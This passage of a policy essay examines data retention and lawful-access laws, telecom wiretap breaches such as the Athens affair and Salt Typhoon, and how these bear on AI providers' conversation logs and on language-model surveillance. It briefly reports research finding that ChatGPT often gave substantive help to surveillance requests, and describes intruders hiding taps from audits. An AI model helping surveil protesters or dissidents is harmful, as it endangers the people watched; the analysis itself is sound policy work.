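The European Commission has been preparing a replacement for the directive since it set up an expert group in 2023. González Vidal and Mildebrath (2026), in *Towards new EU data retention rules*, report that as of July 2026 the Commission had not published the impact assessment it had planned to finish by March. The Commission had suggested that a proposal might follow by the end of June, but the prospects for one had become less certain because at least one influential member state had reservations.

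Most governments want the new law to cover messaging services. Heise online's *Data Retention* lists WhatsApp, Signal, Threema and Telegram, which would have to store who messaged whom and when, but not what they wrote. The plans do not mention AI services. Chatbots would also fit badly under EU telecoms law, which defines a messaging service as one that lets people communicate with each other, because a chatbot's user is the only person in the conversation. Lawmakers would therefore have to add AI providers deliberately. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, has warned against extending the storage duty to all present and future companies that handle data.

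In Canada, Bill C-22, the Lawful Access Act, would let the government require electronic service providers to keep metadata, which *Minister now open to trimming metadata retention period in 'lawful access' bill* (Bronskill, 2026) describes as the digital traces of a communication without its text. *Decrypting Bill C-22, Part 2* (Lyn, Reardon and Nesbitt, 2026) examines the version that the House of Commons passed on 18 June, which cuts the maximum retention period from one year to six months.

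In November a Senate committee considered an amendment that would have limited retention to metadata companies already collect, as the 2006 directive did. Officials objected that companies do not always keep the signals between phones and cell towers, which can show where a phone has been. *The Bill C-22 Surveillance Map* (Geist, 2026) reports that one official told senators the change "would undermine one of the key goals of the legislation". The committee rejected the amendment eight to five. Those signals could be the best evidence available when police are looking for a missing child, but a company can supply them only if it has already stored the signals from millions of phones.

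The Senate added a requirement that the cabinet be satisfied that every duty it imposes by regulation is necessary and proportionate. On 4 December the government gave notice that it would ask the House to remove this test, according to Geist's *Removing the Guardrails* (2026). A law professor had already warned that the retention provision could be unconstitutional, The Canadian Press reported in *Liberals' 'lawful access' bill vulnerable to constitutional challenge* (2026). Removing the test seems unwise even from the government's point of view, because judges will probably review the law for proportionality.

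Bill C-22 may well apply to AI services. Its predecessor, Bill C-2 of 2025, defined an electronic service to include almost any processing or storage of digital information, which would cover a chatbot. If C-22 keeps that definition, the cabinet could by regulation require AI providers to retain metadata, without another vote in Parliament.

### One telephone number, three steps

The American scheme grew out of section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001. It let the FBI obtain business records with an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, if they were relevant to a terrorism or espionage investigation. From 2006 the court accepted that practically all American call records were relevant, because the National Security Agency (NSA) could not know in advance which ones it would need. Large telephone companies sent their records to the NSA every day. The records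 included the numbers, time and length of each call, without names or content, and the NSA kept them for five years. The public learned of the program in June 2013 from documents that the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked.

Analysts could search the database only from a starting number that an authorized NSA official had linked to terrorism on reasonable suspicion. A query returned every number that had been in contact with the starting number, the contacts of those numbers, and the contacts of those contacts. If a suspect had called a dentist, the dentist a patient, and the patient her sister, the sister's number would appear in the results.

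The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, assumed in its January 2014 report that each telephone number has 75 contacts that nobody else in the chain shares.

| Step | Calculation | Numbers reached |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contacts | 75 | 75 |
| Their contacts | 75 × 75 | 5,625 |
| The contacts of those | 75 × 75 × 75 | 421,875 |
| All three steps | | 427,575 |

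People's contacts overlap, so a real query would have reached fewer people than this. But the NSA started from nearly 300 numbers in 2012, and queries on them would have covered more than 120 million numbers if no contacts had overlapped. The results also went into a second database, which analysts could search without showing suspicion again.

### What the program found

The Board studied the cases the government had offered as successes, including classified material, and found none involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the program had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the Board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. By three votes to two,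 the Board concluded that section 215 did not authorize the program and recommended ending it.

The program's defenders argued that call records could have revealed that Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the hijackers of 11 September 2001, was in the United States, because he had telephoned a known al-Qaeda house in Yemen from San Diego. The Board replied that the agencies already knew about the house and the man but had failed to share the information, and that they could have asked the phone companies for calls to that one number. The two dissenting members argued that counting foiled plots was too narrow a test, because the records also let investigators quickly rule out American links to a foreign plot. That is a real benefit, but it is hard to see why it required a five-year record of everyone's calls.

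In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorized the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The next month Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection and left the records with the phone companies. The NSA now needed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's approval for each target, and the companies then handed over call records for the target and the target's direct contacts.

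In 2018 the NSA had 11 targets under this system and still received 434 million call records, involving about 19 million different phone numbers or similar identifiers. That year it also announced that it was deleting all the records it had received since 2015, because companies had sent some it had no right to receive. It stopped using the system in early 2019, and the legal authority for it lapsed in March 2020. A second Board report found that the reformed program had cost $100 million and led to 15 intelligence reports, only two of which gave the FBI information it did not already have.

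Leaving call records with the companies stopped the government from holding a copy of everyone's records, and requiring a court-approved target prevented general searches. But these rules did not keep the results small, because their size depended on how many steps from the target a search could go, which a legislature has to decide separately.

### Does retention solve crimes?

Retaining phone records might help ordinary policing more than counterterrorism, since the records are useful in many kinds of investigation. The evidence from Europe is thin, even though countries there introduced and abandoned retention at different times, which should make its effects easier to study. Mildebrath and González Vidal report that law enforcement bodies in a 2020 study for the European Commission could not say in how many cases the records had been decisive.

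Germany kept telephone and internet records only from 2008 until March 2010, when its Constitutional Court struck down the law. Between 1987 and 2010, the share of recorded crimes that police solved did not change in any way that matched the start or end of this record-keeping. Switzerland had stored such records for about ten years by 2009 without solving systematically more crimes than Germany. But police use phone records in only a small fraction of cases, so these comparisons would not show an effect limited to a few hundred serious ones.

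The European Parliamentary Research Service's *General data retention / effects on crime* (2020) compares retention laws with crime and clearance rates in selected member states. Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament for the Pirate Party, concluded from it that retention had made no statistically significant difference in any country. Such a comparison can't show that, because crime also changes with unemployment, the age of the population and much else. Breyer also argues that retention pushes criminals toward unregistered SIM cards and anonymization tools.

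A more careful study, *Crime Prevention Effects of Data Retention Policies* (Maennig and Wilhelm, 2023), suggests the opposite. It examined 147 regions in 12 countries from 2000 to 2019 using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in crime after a country adopts retention with the change over the same years in countries that have not yet adopted it. It also controlled for income, unemployment, education, age and population density. The table shows the estimated effect on total recorded crime.

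| Years after adoption | Main estimate | Without separate regional trends | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.1% | 0.0% | +0.8% |
| 1 | −4.9% | −1.3% | +1.7% |
| 2 | −8.3% | −4.1% | +1.4% |
| 3 | −9.7% | −5.9% | +0.9% |

The conventional method gives the opposite result because it also uses early adopters as a baseline for later ones. If crime is still falling in the early countries, the later ones look worse by comparison. Maennig and Wilhelm are right to prefer the newer estimator, which avoids this comparison. Consistent with their result, total crime rose by about 4% in the years after countries abandoned retention.

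The results are still uncertain, partly because removing the regional trends halves the estimate for the second year. Maennig and Wilhelm also calculate their margins of error as if each region were a separate case, although the laws changed in whole countries. With only 12 countries, the real uncertainty is probably larger than they report. They found no effect on violent crime, but the groups of regions were already diverging on that measure before the laws changed.

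A 2026 version of the study, which covers 11 countries, found that property crime fell by 7–8% after two years while clearance rates rose only slightly, so even a correct estimate would not mean that the records solved many more crimes. In the University of Hamburg's *The Impact of Data Retention on Crime* (2026), Maennig attributes the fall to offenders becoming more afraid of being caught and says the effect may fade as they adapt.

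Police arguments for keeping these records rely more on particular investigations than on national rates. Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agencies for police and judicial cooperation, warn that companies routinely delete traffic data before investigators request it. An IP address may be the only lead in an online crime, and fraud or child abuse often comes to light months later. One German investigator compared an internet without stored addresses to road traffic without license plates. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this kind of argument in 2024, although it acknowledged that nobody had supported it with empirical data.

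But police seldom need old records. When the Commission evaluated the directive in 2011, about 90% of the data that police requested were no more than six months old, and about 70% were no more than three. Germany's government has proposed a law that would make internet companies keep IP addresses for three months. It would also let police order companies to preserve some other data for up to three months, once they had a reason.

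### From call records to prompts

Metering records are the closest equivalent in AI to call records, but they are much less useful to an investigator because they don't identify a second person. The NSA's method of tracing contacts outward from one phone number would not work on a chatbot's billing data. It could work on the logs of an AI agent that sends emails and makes appointments, since those logs identify the people the agent contacts.

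Separate storage could protect metering records well. A provider could keep names, token counts and text in different systems, and the law could require a judge's approval before anyone combined the data.

Prompts, unlike the records kept under the directive, are content. In 2014 the Court of Justice found that the directive left the core of the right to privacy intact, but only because it excluded content. A year later, in *Schrems*, the Court ruled that a law allowing authorities general access to the content of communications violates that core. A European law that made AI providers keep everyone's prompts for the police would therefore be harder to defend than the directive, which the Court struck down. Its defenders could argue that the police would read only individual conversations, with a warrant, and the Court has not ruled on such a scheme.

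The argument about coverage applies almost unchanged to AI usage records. A universal logging duty would store the questions of more than a billion people because a few of those people might be dangerous. A short retention period would probably not make the duty lawful, since courts rejected Germany's ten-week rule. The AI Act's logs are easier to defend because they cover only high-risk systems. Voluntary retention by a provider, such as Anthropic's 30 days, falls outside these rulings, although EU data protection law still applies to it.

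Targeted retention is difficult to design for AI. Police can ask a telephone company to keep records from the area around an airport, but a dangerous prompt can come from anywhere. Legislators might instead require providers to keep text only from accounts with a safety flag, but the archive would still be very large if the classifier flagged about 120,000 harmless people a week, as in the earlier invented example.

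The 2020 ruling also limits automated searches. A government may order companies to run automated analysis on all their traffic and location data only for national security, for a limited time, with independent review and a human check of each match. The criteria must be set in advance and may not come from a system that keeps learning on its own. A government that wanted AI providers to scan conversations for planned violence would have trouble meeting these conditions, because most such violence is ordinary crime, not a threat to national security, and few people could state the criteria a trained classifier uses.

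Of the telecom approaches, freezing data on suspicion transfers best to AI providers. American police can already ask an AI provider to preserve one account while they seek a warrant, and the provider can go on deleting everyone else's text. This does not help when a crime surfaces a year later and the text may already be deleted, or when the provider never stored it. Mildebrath and González Vidal note that campaigners in the telecom debate point out that Signal's design makes it impossible to keep some of the metadata a new law might demand. A retention duty for AI providers would likewise be incompatible with zero data retention.

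The deterrence that Maennig and Wilhelm found would also work differently with questions than with theft. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped suddenly after the NSA revelations of June 2013. Reading those articles was legal, and the call-records program did not cover web browsing. If a government announced that it was keeping everyone's prompts, some people would probably stop asking about drug overdoses or extremist groups, including many with good reasons to ask.

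## Wiretap access built into telephone networks

Retention laws govern what telephone companies must store, but wiretap laws also affect how the companies build their networks, because the equipment must be able to copy live calls for the police. The main American law of this kind, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA), is a useful precedent for any rule that would make AI providers build in access for the state.

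### What CALEA requires

For most of the twentieth century, police could tap a telephone by attaching equipment to the suspect's line. Mobile phones have no fixed line, and digital switches and call forwarding made other taps harder too. Congress passed CALEA so that police could still carry out surveillance despite such changes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*.

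The text, U.S. Congress' *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994), requires telephone carriers to be able to do four things when they receive a court order or other lawful authorization:

- isolate one subscriber's communications and let the government intercept them, without anyone else's
- supply information that identifies the calls, such as the numbers at each end
- deliver all this to a place away from the carrier's premises
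- keep the tap unobtrusive and protect the privacy of everyone it doesn't cover

The Act requires a carrier employee to activate each interception on the carrier's premises, after a court order or other lawful authorization, so an FBI agent may not switch on a tap remotely.

The government and the carriers shared the cost of building in wiretap access. For equipment installed by 1 January 1995, the Attorney General could pay for the changes. If the carrier asked for payment and the Attorney General refused, the equipment counted as compliant until the carrier replaced it or upgraded it significantly. Carriers paid to make newer equipment compliant unless the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) found that compliance was not reasonably achievable. Congress authorized $500 million for the program.

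In March 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to extend the law to the internet. The FCC (2005) extended it to companies that provide broadband over their own facilities and to internet calling services that connect to the ordinary telephone network, and gave both 18 months to comply. A federal appeals court upheld the extension (Converge Digest, *Court affirms FCC VoIP CALEA ruling*).

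CALEA exempts "information services", a category that includes offering a capability for generating, storing, processing or retrieving information over telecommunications. A chatbot fits that definition well, so AI providers have no duty under CALEA to build in access. The FCC extended CALEA to broadband by rule, relying on a clause about services that replace a substantial part of local telephone service, so it probably couldn't add AI providers the same way.

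The Act also doesn't make a carrier decrypt a message unless the carrier supplied the encryption and holds the key. If the person with the numb hand asks a chatbot about it from home, the broadband company must be able to copy the traffic for the police, but the traffic is encrypted between the browser and the AI provider, and the company has no key. Police who want the text have to take a warrant to the AI provider.

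### How intruders tapped the Greek prime minister

Vodafone's Greek network used switches, the computers that connect calls, made by the Swedish company Ericsson. An upgrade in early 2003 installed a component that could copy calls for the police. Vodafone had not bought the companion program in which staff enter each warrant, so its switches could tap calls but Vodafone had no system for managing the taps. In *The Athens Affair*, Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstruct what happened next from parliamentary testimony and technical documents.

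Between 4 and 10 August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, intruders installed their own software in three of Vodafone's switching centers. The software altered 29 blocks of code while the switches kept running. When a target made or received a call, the switch sent a copy of the conversation to one of 14 mobile phones the intruders had registered. The roughly 100 targets included Prime Minister Costas Karamanlis and his wife; the ministers of defense, foreign affairs and justice; peace activists; and an employee of the US embassy.

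An auditor could normally find unauthorized taps by comparing the taps running on a switch with the warrants that staff had entered. But the intruders' software kept its list of targets in its own part of the memory, where such an audit would not have found it. Anyone could also turn off the switch's activity log, and the alarm that should have reported that the log was off, by typing an innocuous command followed by six spaces.

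The intruders were discovered because an update they made to their software on 24 January 2005 stopped some text messages from being delivered. Vodafone asked Ericsson to find out why, and Ericsson reported the unauthorized software on 4 March. Four days later Vodafone's chief executive in Greece ordered technicians to remove it, which probably warned the intruders before the police could trace the 14 phones.

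Much of the other evidence was already gone or soon disappeared. Vodafone kept the switches' activity logs for only five days to leave room for billing data. In July an upgrade wiped records of who had logged in to the management system, and the company destroyed a visitors' book on its normal schedule. Greece's communications privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million. In 2015 Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a former CIA officer at the US embassy, but the case has never been fully explained.

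Deleting these logs so quickly did little for customers' privacy, because the logs recorded what people did to the switches, not what customers said. An AI provider could delete conversations within days but keep for years the record of who opened them. Prevelakis and Spinellis also recommend a separate computer for monitoring, so that software on a compromised switch cannot alter the evidence.

### Salt Typhoon

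In October 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese government, had reached systems American carriers use to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. The following month the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people (mostly in government or politics), and copied some information that was subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests.

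Unlike some press accounts, the official statement doesn't say that the hackers switched on taps of their own. The loss was still serious, because a list of the numbers the FBI is watching could tell a foreign government which of its agents the FBI has discovered. But repealing CALEA would not have protected call records, because carriers also keep those for their own purposes.

Estimates of the Salt Typhoon campaign's size have grown. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, counts at least nine major American providers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, and reports that the hackers targeted Donald Trump's phone while he was a presidential candidate. In August 2025 the FBI and its allies warned that the campaign had targeted more than 200 American companies and reached 80 countries, according to SiliconANGLE's *FBI and allies warn Salt Typhoon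 cyber campaign has targeted 200 US* (2025). T-Mobile largely escaped. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) describes how the company's security chief and three colleagues cut a cable at a data center to expel the hackers.

Nobody outside the investigation can be sure the intruders have gone. CISA (2025) announced a joint advisory that describes Chinese state hackers, whose activity overlaps with Salt Typhoon's, as seeking long-term access. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a House investigation into three Chinese state-owned carriers that had kept equipment or connections in the United States. One of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers.

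In June 2022 a report commissioned by CISA warned the government of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telephone networks, and CISA kept it from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that earlier publication would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the attacks. That is possible, but a former official quoted by Gallagher says the hackers used one weakness the report identified, an old protocol called SS7, only for early reconnaissance. In January 2025 the FCC interpreted CALEA as requiring carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access, but it withdrew that interpretation in November 2025 under new leadership.

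Hackers have also attacked the government's own systems. On 17 February 2026 the FBI noticed unusual activity on a network it uses to manage wiretaps and other surveillance. The network holds material that companies handed over in response to legal demands, according to Security Boulevard's *FBI is Investigating the ‘Sophisticated’ Hack of Its Surveillance System* (2026). The FBI classified the breach as a "major incident", and TechRepublic's *FBI Declares Surveillance System Breach a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) attributes it to hackers linked to China. DiMolfetta's *Trump acknowledges FBI crime database hack as scope remains unclear* (2026) reports that in November Trump acknowledged a separate hack of the national crime database that police use to track wanted people. Even if a carrier's own network is secure, hackers may still steal its customers' data from the agency that received it.

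### Britain's secret order to Apple

Apple normally holds the keys to customers' iCloud backups, so it can open a backup when it receives a warrant. An optional setting called Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys for most data on the user's own devices, so Apple cannot read that data.

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the home secretary give a company a "technical capability notice", an order to maintain the ability to help investigators. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that the government secretly gave Apple a notice covering users worldwide in January 2025. Court documents describe it as requiring Apple to remove electronic protection where "reasonably practicable". In February, Apple stopped offering new users in Britain Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that extends end-to-end encryption to most iCloud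 data. Apple said it had never built a master key to its products and never would.

American officials objected to the order, and in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. The Financial Times reported that the British government had issued a replacement in September, which was believed to cover only British users. Apple's first legal challenge ended in October, and the company began another in July 2026.

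On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears some national security cases, confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. The government had argued that admitting this would damage national security. The judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), had before them years of press reports and Gabbard's post, which had more than three million views. The notice's content remains secret, and the tribunal expects to consider in the first half of 2027 whether the notice is lawful.

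New British users still could not turn the setting on as of 21 November, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). Users who already had it on will have to turn it off to keep using iCloud, but Apple had not set a deadline.

By withdrawing the protection only in Britain, Apple avoided building a way to decrypt data that other governments could have demanded and hackers could have stolen. But the British government still got much of what it wanted, because Apple can open the backups of anyone who doesn't have the setting. Those users are also more exposed if someone breaks into Apple's systems. They can at least see that the setting is missing, whereas they would have kept trusting a secretly weakened version.

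CALEA's encryption rule would probably have avoided the dispute, since a company that doesn't hold the key has no duty to decrypt. The drawback is that American police sometimes get nothing from a valid warrant.

### Whether access can stay in the right hands

The security objection to built-in access is that the system works for anyone with the right password or command, whether or not they have a warrant, so an intruder who obtains these gets the same power as the police. Spinellis's *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* reports that the cryptographer Matt Blaze saw the Greek case as evidence that interception interfaces become inviting targets for abuse. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin agreed and stressed the need for good logs and procedures.

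These systems are especially useful to intruders because they work in secret. A lawful tap must not alert the suspect, so the equipment copies calls without any sign the customer could notice. The intruders in Athens could take over a function that already copied calls secretly.

Defenders of lawful access reply that carriers have served wiretaps for decades with few known breaches, which is why the Greek and Salt Typhoon cases stand out. American courts have recently authorized roughly two to three thousand criminal wiretaps a year. The British government adds that a judge can already authorize access to a criminal's home, parcels or car. A spokesperson quoted in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) said that the government "never has direct access to a company's communications systems or data". If every company made its records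 unreadable, warrants would do much less to help victims of serious crimes.

The low number of known breaches is weak evidence that such access is safe, because Vodafone discovered the Greek taps only through the intruders' mistake. The argument about warrants is better, but it supports some kinds of access more than others. Copying one person's calls on a judge's order creates a limited risk, while a method of decrypting every customer's backups creates a much larger one, because a single theft could expose everyone.

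### A regulator's connection to AI logs

A standing connection to an AI provider might be a web page where an official enters an account number, a period or a phrase and immediately sees the matching conversations, or a continuous feed of conversations with safety flags. The American, European and Canadian measures described earlier don't require either. A regulator might still want one to avoid the delay of asking each time and to avoid revealing to the provider whom it was interested in.

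Such a connection would be a richer target than a telephone switch because it would expose past conversations. The intruders in Athens heard only calls made after they had installed their software, and someone had to listen to them. An intruder in a chatbot's logs could take everything still stored and search it by keyword. If a hundred officials each exchanged 2,000 words a day with a chatbot that kept their conversations, a year's logs would hold 73 million words, or roughly 440 megabytes of text, which would download in minutes on an ordinary internet connection. The logs might contain draft speeches, medical questions and, where an agent had worked for the officials, emails from other people and the cookies that keep the officials logged in to other sites.

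The risk depends heavily on who can search the logs and where the copies go.

| Arrangement | What an intruder with an official's login could get | What investigators would lose |
|---|---|---|
| The provider sends the agency a copy of its logs | Everyone's conversations, including those the provider has since deleted | Nothing |
| The agency searches the provider's logs through a standing connection | Any conversation the provider still has | Conversations the provider has deleted |
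| The provider's staff answer each request | The answers to past requests, and perhaps to forged ones | Speed, and secrecy from the provider |
| The provider stores no text | No past conversations | All past conversations |

Having the company serve each request would extend CALEA's rule that an employee must activate every tap. It also follows the British government's description of its powers. Staff can still be deceived. In 2022 Bloomberg reported that hackers posing as police had used forged emergency requests to obtain customer data from Apple and Meta. But each forged request gives the hackers only the data it specifies, and staff can call the police force to check before they reply. A standing connection would let the hackers search everyone's data until somebody noticed.

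Access logs can help reveal misuse, provided an intruder cannot rewrite them. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so changing one entry breaks the chain of fingerprints from that point on. The provider could keep the log on a separate computer and send the latest fingerprint to a court every day. An auditor could then compare the log with the court's own list of orders. If the court had issued 146 warrants and the log showed 150 disclosures under warrants, the provider would have to explain the other four. The intruders' software in Athens evaded this kind of check, but there the evidence was on the machine they controlled.

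The log covers only access through the official route, so an intruder who copies the underlying database may leave no entry. Salt Typhoon's theft of call records suggests that any company storing data for its own purposes faces this danger. The best protection is to store less text, although sealed hardware may eventually limit what an intruder can read. Providers should also guard the list of government requests as carefully as the conversations, since it shows who is under investigation.

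Handling requests one at a time can be too slow in an emergency. If attackers are moving through a hospital's network on a Sunday night, investigators can't wait until Monday for an answer. A law could require large providers to have staff on call at all hours, which would cost them far less than a breach of everyone's logs. It could also let inspectors check records of their choice on the company's premises, so that regulators would not have to rely on what the provider chose to send.

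The ruling in Apple's case could affect how freely AI providers can choose these designs. Apple disputes whether the Investigatory Powers Act can regulate the privacy protections a company offers. The Act defines telecommunications operators broadly and may well cover chatbots. If Apple loses, a British government could try to order an AI provider to keep conversations readable, and the provider might have to withdraw its no-storage option in Britain without being allowed to explain why.

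## Concentration of the records in a few companies

A standing connection to a single AI provider could expose the records of a very large number of people, because three American companies account for most use of commercial models. OpenAI has about 1.2 billion weekly users. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said on 28 October 2026 that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*. Many people use both, so the two figures can't be added.

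Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, so its share depends heavily on what one measures. The first row of the table comes from Similarweb, which tracks web traffic, and the second comes from Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic.

| Measure | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to chatbot websites, January 2026 | 64.5% | 21.5% | 2% | 12% |
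| Business spending on access to models, 2025 | 27% | 21% | 40% | 12% |

Both rows are about a year old, and the first leaves out phone apps. Anthropic's share is probably larger now. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* reports that the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times that of a year earlier. American competition authorities measure concentration by adding the squares of companies' market shares, and they call a market highly concentrated if the total is above 1,800. The total is about 2,800 for business spending and about 4,600 for website visits.

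These shares don't directly show what records each provider holds. A hospital with zero data retention counts toward a provider's share, although the provider stores none of its text. If a small company builds a diet app on OpenAI's API, OpenAI receives what the app's users type, and those users may not know OpenAI is involved.

Open-weight models reduce what the large providers see, but by less than their popularity suggests. Menlo Ventures estimated that they made up 11% of business use in 2025. Late that year, OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests to many models, found that open-weight models handled about a third of its tokens. Most of those requests still went to a hosting company, which could log them as OpenAI or Google would. Only people who run a model on their own machines keep their requests from every provider, and nobody has a good count of them. Download counts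 are a poor guide because automated systems download the same model repeatedly.

### Reading a billion conversations

Until recently, a company that held a billion conversations could store and search them but had no way to read them all. If each conversation were 1,000 tokens long and took a person two minutes to read, reading them all would take 33 million hours, or about 17,000 years of full-time work. A small model that costs 10 cents per million tokens could read them all for about $100,000.

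Language models also make it possible to search records by meaning. A keyword search for "strike" finds everyone who typed the word, including baseball fans. A model can look for people who seem to be organizing their coworkers, whatever words they use, and rank them by how determined they sound. Earlier programs mostly had to infer such things from metadata. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain and Vincent, 2026) describes SKYNET, which the NSA used to analyze the communication metadata of 55 million people and estimate who had links to terrorism. The paper also cites earlier research warning that language models could make it much cheaper to censor people and identify political dissent. When Hussain and Vincent sent ChatGPT surveillance requests, it often gave substantive help.

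If a model searched everyone's records for a rare offense, it would produce a long list of mostly innocent people, because even a small error rate would wrongly flag more people than there are offenders. An official could have another model write a plausible summary of each case, which would make the list look more reliable than it is.

Providers have a good reason to read at this scale, because that is how they find users who are themselves running surveillance. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts it linked to China. According to Hussain and Vincent, the users had ChatGPT debug code for a tool that watched social media for human rights protests and was meant to pass its findings to the Chinese authorities. They also had it write sales pitches for the tool and translate announcements of protests. In October 2025 OpenAI reported another user who wanted help with a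 proposal to compare the travel bookings of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, with police records.

Outsiders can check very little of what OpenAI reports about government-linked users. OpenAI has the conversations, decides which accounts to link to a government, and chooses which cases to publish. Researchers can look for the users' public posts and websites, but they can't tell whether OpenAI was right to link the users to China or how many similar users it missed. Security researchers similarly complained that Anthropic's 2025 report on Chinese hackers gave them few technical details to test. An auditor allowed to examine a random sample of banned accounts could check these claims without receiving everyone else's conversations.

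OpenAI also saw only part of the operation it reported in February 2025. It said the monitoring tool appeared to run on a version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, so no provider could see the surveillance itself. A provider that can find the people building a tool to track protesters could also find the protesters, if a government required it to.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The largest conflict between a government and an AI provider in 2026 was about how the government could use a model, not about the logs of the provider's other users. It is still relevant to those logs because it shows what a government can do to a company that refuses its demands.

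American defense agencies have used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes what followed in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

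On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply its models without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for companies that might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with it.

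Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Department, and it published an account of it the next day. It said that its safety systems, the contract and existing law would prevent mass surveillance of Americans, and that it opposed the designation of Anthropic. After criticism, it added a clause on 2 March. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the clause rules out domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially bought personal data, and that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement.

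The part of OpenAI's amended Defense Department deal that covers bought data is useful, because an agency can lawfully buy records that it might need a warrant to demand. The rest is weaker than it sounds, because its wording is that the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance*. If an analyst used the system to sort foreign messages that happened to include thousands of Americans' messages, the Department could say that it had not intended to watch Americans. The Intercept (2026) described OpenAI's messages about the deal as muddled. The public has had trouble judging such contracts because The Intercept had to sue to obtain the Department's agreements with AI companies, as Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

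The courts have split, partly because Hegseth used two statutes that define a supply chain risk differently. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on the older statute, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing. She added that the Department was still free to choose another supplier.

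On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) explains that the 2018 statute covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it stops working as intended. The majority held that a supplier's good motives don't matter. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law required deception or subversion. She also thought that, under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to agree or be treated as a security threat too.

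Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge*, 2026). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree. For now, Judge Lin's ruling has removed the government-wide ban, but the exclusion from the Department's own systems stands. By September the Department was close to moving all its classified AI work off Claude (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

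The government's position has merit. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the Department has no interest in it, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but that the military can't depend on a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's managers. If existing law permits too much surveillance, Congress is the right body to change it. But Congress has been slow to do so, and neither a contract dispute nor a ban on the supplier is a substitute for legislation.

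Anthropic also had no way to enforce its two restrictions. It could not see the Department's prompts or the risk score that the government version of Claude gave each one. When one of its executives questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, the Department cited the question as a reason to distrust the company. The government therefore had more privacy from its AI provider than anyone on a personal plan has. That makes sense for military secrets, but it means that a provider's promise to prevent state surveillance gives little protection unless someone independent can inspect how the state uses the model.

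### Character.AI's chats go to auction

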